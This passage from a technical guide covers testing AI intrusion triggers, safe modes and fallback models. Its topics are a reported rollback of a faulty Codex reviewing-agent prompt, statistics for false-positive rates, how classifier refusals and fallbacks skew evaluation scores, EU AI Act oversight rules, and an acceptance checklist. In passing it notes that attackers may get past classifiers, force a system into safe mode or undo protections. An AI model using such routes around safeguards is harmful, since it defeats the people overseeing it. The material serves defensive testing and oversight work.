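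The team also needs to rehearse undoing a bad update. Vaughan, in *The Guardian False-Positive Crisis*, describes a rollback in July 2026, after OpenAI changed the instructions for Codex's reviewing agent. By Vaughan's account, the faulty version appeared on 9 July and treated ordinary uploads of code to private storage as attempts to steal data. Vaughan quotes OpenAI's release note of 13 July, which says the earlier policy, request format and tool behaviour were restored "after rolling back a prompting regression". The quoted note does not describe the symptoms or say how many users were affected, so those details are less certain.

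If Vaughan's description is right, a replay that included ordinary code uploads would probably have caught the error. The quoted note lists three things that OpenAI had to restore together, so a team should save the threshold, instructions, model version and tool settings as one package. Reinstalling the old package does not lift restrictions that the faulty one has already imposed, so the team also needs a separate, tested way to find the people affected and restore their access. An intruder might also try to undo the latest protections, so two people should have to approve a rollback.

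### How many sessions are enough

The false-positive rate may be above zero even if a test produces no false triggers. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no false triggers in n independent legitimate sessions is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance is 5% when p is roughly 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. A test with no false triggers in 3,000 such sessions therefore supports a rate below about 0.1% with 95% confidence.

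A rate just below 0.1% could still mean nearly 1,000 false triggers a day in a service with a million legitimate sessions a day. To support the earlier suggested cap of one wrongful suspension per 10,000 legitimate sessions, the team would need 30,000 such sessions without a false trigger. One false trigger in 3,000 sessions raises the upper limit on the rate from 0.1% to about 0.16%, and two raise it to 0.21%.

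A trigger that meets the required false-positive rate will often fail a test that allows no false positives. If its true rate is 0.05%, half the permitted maximum, it has only a 22% chance of getting through 3,000 sessions without one. After a failure, the team should collect more sessions and keep all the results, because repeating the test until one sample has no false positives would make the 95% confidence level meaningless. If the team adjusts the threshold after seeing the results, it needs new sessions for the next test.

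The sessions also have to be independent, which they often aren't. If 100 people supply 30 sessions each and the trigger reacts to something permanent about a person, such as their VPN, the 3,000 sessions provide little more information than 100 independent sessions would, and the rule can show only that the rate is below about 3%. The team should also test travellers and security staff separately, with enough sessions from each group.

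The same calculation applies to missed intrusions. If the trigger catches all 60 simulated intrusions in a test, the result supports a miss rate below 5%. If it misses three, the upper limit on the miss rate is about 12%. These figures apply only to intrusions like the simulated ones, and a real attacker may choose a method that nobody simulated.

### Recording which model answered

If an evaluator records only which model was requested, the score may include answers from a different model. UK AISI's *Fallbacks*, part of the documentation for the institute's testing software Inspect, warns that a refused task typically scores zero and looks the same as a failed attempt. Suppose a model solves 70% of the tasks it answers, but classifiers block one task in ten. If blocked tasks score zero, its overall score is 63%. If a weaker model takes over the blocked tasks and solves half of them, the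 score is 68%. All three figures are correct, but the first measures the model on the tasks it answers, the second measures the model with its classifiers, and the third measures the model with both classifiers and a fallback model.

The mistake matters more in tests of dangerous abilities. A low score may mean that the model lacks the ability, or that a classifier sent the difficult tasks to a weaker model. In the second case, anyone who got past the classifier would have access to a more capable model than the score suggests.

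The evaluation framework Inspect records the model requested, the model that answered and the number of requests that fell back to a weaker model. The count includes later turns that go straight to the weaker model. It also includes fallbacks from any model that grades the answers, which could change a score even if the tested model worked normally. When a fallback model answers, the record lacks the category of the original refusal. An evaluator can make refusals count as errors, but some agent programs catch all errors and would hide the refusals too.

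UK AISI says that Inspect gives a warning and ignores the fallback setting when Claude runs through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud service. A team should therefore test the safe mode on the platform its customers will use.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or control safety functions in critical infrastructure, so that people can oversee them effectively. A general chatbot is not high-risk just because it is capable. Where appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing a high-risk system must be able to override its output and interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that stops it in a safe state, which cutting the power to a moving machine may not do.

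Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. It mentions backup or fail-safe plans as one way to achieve this, so it does not require every provider to build an automatic safe mode. It also requires resilience against outsiders who exploit weaknesses to alter a system's use, outputs or performance. This could cover an attacker who forces a system into safe mode, though the article does not mention that case.

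The Act as adopted in 2024 set both articles to apply from 2 August 2026 to the high-risk uses it lists, and from 2 August 2027 to high-risk AI in products that EU safety law already covers. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. The dates now in force are in the consolidated text.

### Acceptance checklist

The limits in this table are examples for the service with a million sessions a day. A team should set its own limits before testing and repeat the relevant tests whenever it changes the model, the classifier, the threshold or the tools.

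| Measure | Test | Example of an acceptable result |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful suspensions | Replay and unenforced trial, using sessions that played no part in setting the threshold | With 95% confidence, fewer than one per 10,000 legitimate sessions |
| False triggers among travellers and security staff | The same tests, with each group counted separately | With 95% confidence, below 0.1% in each group |
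| Intrusions caught | 60 simulated intrusions of each kind the trigger should detect | At least 57 of each kind, which supports a detection rate above about 87% |
| Speed | Drill, timed from the first signal to the restriction | Faster than the simulated intruder can finish copying the files |
| Response to faults | Switch off each detector, login service and approval channel in turn | The system fails open or closed as the design specifies, every time |
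| Fallback capacity | Load test that includes later requests in the same conversations | The fallback model handles ten times the usual load for an hour |
| Fallback safety | The same attacks on the normal system and the safe mode | No kind of attack succeeds more often in the safe mode |
| Deliberate triggering | Harmless test text in a shared file | The system blocks the file and stops the runs that read it, and nothing else |
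| Records | Compare the logs with the test plan | Every restricted answer has the model requested, the model that answered and the reason, if known |
| Restoring access | Weekend drill with an owner and an impostor | The owner has full service within four hours, and the impostor fails |
| Rollback | Rehearsal on the live service | The old version is running within 15 minutes, and wrongly restricted users have access within an hour |
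| Safe stop, for machines only | Cut the network connection during each type of movement | The machine reaches a safe state without outside help |
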